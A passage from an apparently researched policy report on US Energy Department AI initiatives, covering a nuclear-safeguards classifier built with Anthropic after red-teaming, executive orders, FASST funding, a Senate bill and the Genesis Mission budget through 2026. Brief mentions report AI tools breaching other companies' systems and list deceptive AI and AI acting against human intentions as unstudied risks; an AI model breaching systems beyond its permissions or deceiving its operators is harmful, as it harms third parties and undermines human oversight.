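The clearest result came in August 2025 with a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA and Anthropic had started to develop safeguards together after a year of red-teaming, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes, and they built the classifier using a list of warning signs from NNSA. It was right 96% of the time in a test on 300 artificial prompts, according to CDO Magazine, but the test was small, and real users may ask questions it did not cover. Anthropic has also used the classifier on actual conversations with Claude, and early data suggested that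 it worked well there, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

Nuclear weapons may be the area where such safeguards add the least. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and mature security systems already reduce the risk from AI substantially, more than they do in biology or cybersecurity. The forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in playing down the danger. But the point is plausible, because anyone building a bomb still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

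The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept the TRAINS taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading AI companies have agreed to let the taskforce evaluate their models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST may have left out nuclear risk because NNSA already tested for it.

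Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals only with their hacking abilities and doesn't mention DOE. It directs the NSA to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and invites developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The Senate bill had no such threshold, but the order doesn't require anyone to withhold a model that meets it, and it rules out compulsory licensing. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finalized the voluntary safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

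The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an AI model with advanced hacking abilities. It also describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

Three days after his order, Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that the new one directs DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to help secure advanced AI. The memorandum still requires national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. In Congress, a bipartisan pair of senators has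 proposed expanding DOE's role with a program to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

DOE still describes safety testing as part of its work. Its AI page, which now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", lists four activities: testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid; building testbeds for developers; working on methods that protect private data; and assessing models' scientific abilities. The list omits two risks that the Senate bill would have required DOE to study: AI that deceives its operators, and AI that acts on its own against human intentions.

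## The money, the bill in Congress and the Genesis Mission, 2024 to 2026

DOE could not carry out FASST without new money. When the department published its roadmap in July 2024, Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, noted that Congress would have to find "millions or even billions of dollars" in an election year. Cost estimates varied widely, partly because they covered different things.

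| Amount | Period | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $455 million | Fiscal 2025 | All AI-related projects at DOE, including existing work | DOE's budget request, reported by AIP |
| $2.4 billion a year, or $12 billion in total | Five years | FASST, including its research centers, training and risk program | The Senate bill, in AGORA |
| Tens of billions of dollars | Five years | What FASST would need, given what companies spend on AI | Divyansh Kaushik's estimate, in Axios |

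The $455 million was 53% more than DOE had spent on AI in fiscal 2023, which implies spending of about $300 million that year. Kaushik called the request "a starting point". A former congressional staffer, whom the laboratories had briefed on their AI plans in 2023, told Axios that they had discussed support in the tens of billions. This account comes from only one anonymous source, but it suggests that the laboratories hoped for far more than DOE requested.

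Rick Stevens gave no total cost for his sketch. He told ASCAC only that it would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate roadmap had proposed for non-defense AI research across the whole government, which was a loose limit for one department's program.

Even the Senate bill's figure was large by DOE's standards. The department's program for advanced scientific computing, which includes the Office of Science's supercomputers, received about $1.04 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). FASST would have received more than twice as much.

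### The Manchin-Murkowski bill

The DOE AI Act would not have provided any money by itself. It was an authorization, which allows Congress to fund a program up to a stated sum, and Congress would still have had to pass an appropriation each year. But the bill would have given FASST a basis in law and limited how DOE could divide the money. According to the text in AGORA, DOE had to:

- set up at least eight AI research centers at national laboratories, chosen by competition, and give each at least $30 million a year for five to seven years;
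- spend at least 10% of the money on education and training;
- hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

With full funding of $2.4 billion a year, at least $240 million would have gone to the centers and at least another $240 million to training. These minimums add up to $480 million, or 20% of the total, although DOE might have been able to count training at the centers toward both. The other $1.92 billion would have been available for data, computers, models and applications.

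The minimums would have mattered much more if Congress had provided less money, because the amount for each center was fixed. With $455 million a year, the centers and training would have taken about $286 million, or 63%, making FASST mainly a network of research centers. Spreading money over many laboratories tends to win votes in Congress, but it does not suit training very large models, which needs a lot of computing power in one place.

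The hiring target was also low compared with Stevens's estimate of 2,000 more staff. At his rate of about 100 people per model, 500 researchers could have staffed five of his 11 models, with nobody left for data or computing. But DOE could have hired more than the minimum, and Stevens was counting all staff, not only researchers.

Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money, Utility Dive reported. He was right about the scientists and the data, which would have been very expensive to replace, but the saving on computers would have been smaller because FASST would have needed new ones.

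The bill also required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the laboratories' May 2023 report, which is further evidence that FASST grew out of the laboratories' proposals.

In September 2024, Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici introduced a less demanding House bill, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It called for at least two research institutes instead of eight centers, and allowed DOE to hire AI researchers without setting a number. It named DOE's science and energy offices as participants, but not NNSA. It also required a data center testbed for energy-efficient AI, much like the one SEAB had recommended two months earlier.

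Neither bill became law. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin left the Senate at the same time.

### Was exascale a good precedent?

DOE's best evidence that it could manage FASST was its record in supercomputing. The Senate bill credited the department with leading the world in designing, building and operating supercomputers "for decades". In November 2025 DOE had the three fastest computers on the TOP500 list, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, according to the House Science Committee. The list omits machines whose owners do not submit results, including many that belong to AI companies. In 2020 ASCAC had already proposed an AI program on the scale of the exascale program.

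The exascale program also had a clear goal, because DOE could measure whether a computer had reached exascale speed. FASST lacked such a goal. Nobody had defined "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", so it would have been hard to tell whether DOE had built them.

Lockwood thought the precedent no longer applied. In supercomputing, DOE had set the direction and companies had followed, but in AI the companies were already far ahead. DOE also had much less influence as a customer. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had reported that four customers accounted for almost half of its revenue in one quarter. According to Lockwood, those customers bought more than DOE's science and nuclear weapons computing programs could afford, so Nvidia had little reason to design chips for DOE.

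He gave the example of tensor cores, the parts of a chip that speed up the arithmetic in AI. They first appeared in a DOE supercomputer, Summit, in 2018, but DOE's announcement of the machine did not mention them. Lockwood concluded that Summit had played no part in their development.

His other complaint was that DOE bought computers too slowly. It requested proposals for Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2022. Microsoft went from hundreds of petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop) to an exaflop in less than two years, while DOE needed four. Elon Musk's company xAI, working with Nvidia, ran the first job on an exascale machine less than three weeks after installing the first rack. The xAI comparison is unfair to DOE because it leaves out the time for planning and ordering, which Frontier's four years include.

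Lockwood advised DOE to buy the same hardware as the AI companies and adapt its scientific software to it. To move faster, Lockwood argued, DOE should accept less oversight, more risk and a higher price for the same performance. Where science did need different chips, DOE could join other buyers to create a market for them.

He was probably right about DOE's buying power, but this was less of a problem for FASST than for traditional supercomputing. Companies already made chips for training AI models, so DOE could use them without influencing their design. Simulations are a harder case because many rely on high-precision arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. Lockwood thought scientists should try to manage with lower precision before asking for special hardware.

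The gap in scale has since widened. Stevens's target for 2030 was 1,000 AI exaflops on 100 megawatts. The largest AI data centers companies now plan would use about a gigawatt, ten times as much. Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, but even a fully funded FASST would have been small next to the largest companies.

### What Congress funded in 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2025, Congress kept most of DOE's accounts at their 2024 levels instead of passing a normal budget (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This left little room for a new program of FASST's size.

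The first new money came in July 2025, when President Trump's tax and spending law gave DOE $150 million, available until September 30, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, 2025). The laboratories were to work with companies to clean and structure DOE's scientific data, and to begin "seed efforts" toward "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The law does not define "self-improving". DOE would share the models with scientists through an "American science cloud".

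The law also gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its work with AI, as APS News (2025) reported. The two sums total $265 million, about 11% of what the Senate bill would have authorized for a single year. Unlike the bill, though, the law provided actual money, much of it for FASST's first pillar, AI-ready data.

Trump signed DOE's fiscal 2026 appropriations on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress had rejected many of the cuts the administration wanted, as the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* describes. The Office of Science received $8.25 billion, $10 million more than the year before, and funding for its computing program rose by about $80 million to $1.12 billion. By then the administration had its own AI program, the Genesis Mission.

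### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, with DOE in the lead. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE is building a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory instruments, data and AI models, and is organizing research on a list of national "challenges".

Wilkinson (2026) notes in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the mission drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had one main goal, Genesis soon had 26.

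DOE announced the first major awards, worth over $320 million, in December 2025. Some of the money came from the July law, according to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The awards covered the American Science Cloud, which stores and distributes data and models; a consortium of laboratories and partners to build AI models; 14 robotics and automation projects; and 37 smaller projects on data and models.

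DOE published the 26 challenges in February 2026. Some have measurable targets. For nuclear power, DOE wants AI to help build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Others include commercial fusion, quantum algorithms and turning old paper records of nuclear research into data that simulations can use.

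This is a lot of goals for the money available. In March DOE offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges, an average of about $14 million each. The Senate bill would have guaranteed every FASST center at least $30 million a year. Some challenges can share tools, such as surrogate models, and funding many projects reduces the damage if a few fail. But a long list also makes it easier to claim success, because some goals will probably be met even if the rest are not.

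Researchers submitted more than 5,000 applications, and DOE chose 278 projects, or fewer than 6%. In October it announced another $159 million for larger second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

### The $5 billion announcement

In July 2026 the administration said that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to Genesis. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes their contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Most of this was probably money the agencies already had or hoped to receive, rather than a new $5 billion from Congress. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the commitment as part of an effort to steer federal science spending toward AI and individual researchers.

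Some of the promised spending was also uncertain. The Department of War (formerly Defense) planned to spend over $200 million on the challenges in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget when the department announced these plans.

According to Wilkinson, companies have promised a further $2.5 billion worth of computing, access to models, tokens and other help. This help is useful to scientists, but DOE can't spend it on salaries or experiments.

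### What Genesis kept from FASST

DOE now lists three pillars for Genesis: the challenges, the platform, and training for scientists and engineers. They retain most of FASST's four pillars.

| FASST pillar | What Genesis does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data | Cleans DOE's data, shares it through the American Science Cloud and adds data from other agencies | Kept and expanded |
| Computing | Builds new supercomputers and uses computing from companies | Kept, with a larger role for companies |
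| Safe, secure and trustworthy models | Develops scientific models and gives researchers access to commercial ones | Models kept, safety no longer part of a pillar |
| Applications | Organizes research around the challenges, which grew from 26 to 33 by November 2026 | Kept and made more central |

Data is still a bottleneck, as Stevens had warned. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson in November 2026 that making existing datasets AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort". The task has also grown, because NASA alone plans to contribute more than 150 petabytes from telescopes and spacecraft.

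On computing, DOE has partly answered Lockwood's complaint about speed. It brought the Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge online in less than a year, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Frontier took much longer, but it was the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list, so some of its technology was new.

Safety changed the most. DOE said the projects it funded in December 2025 should produce "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated" AI. This standard covers whether scientists can trust a model's results, but not the alignment research that the Senate bill would have required. DOE still tests models for dangerous abilities, but outside the three pillars.

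Training, by contrast, is now one of the three pillars of Genesis. It was not a pillar of FASST, although the Senate bill reserved money for it.

The department does little to advertise the connection. FASST's old web address now opens a page that doesn't mention the initiative.

### The budget for 2027

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis. The money would have helped pay for several supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The request was half the annual amount the Senate bill would have authorized for FASST, and it also had to cover quantum research.

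Most of it would have come from existing programs. The administration wanted to move $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science, and the total for all the offices under Gil would have risen by only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee. Biological and environmental research would have lost 54% of its budget and basic energy sciences 20%. These programs run the genomics center, X-ray sources and other facilities that produce much of DOE's data, so the plan would have funded more AI while cutting the experiments that AI for science depends on.

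Gil disputes reports that the office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He may have meant money that Congress had already approved, but the 2027 request would have shifted funds away from other research.

Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. The House bill included no money for the new office and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft on November 12 that capped Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. That is 39% of the request and close to the $455 million that the Biden administration had sought for all of DOE's AI work in fiscal 2025.

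Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding" and could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". In early December 2026, lawmakers had still not agreed on a final amount. DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.
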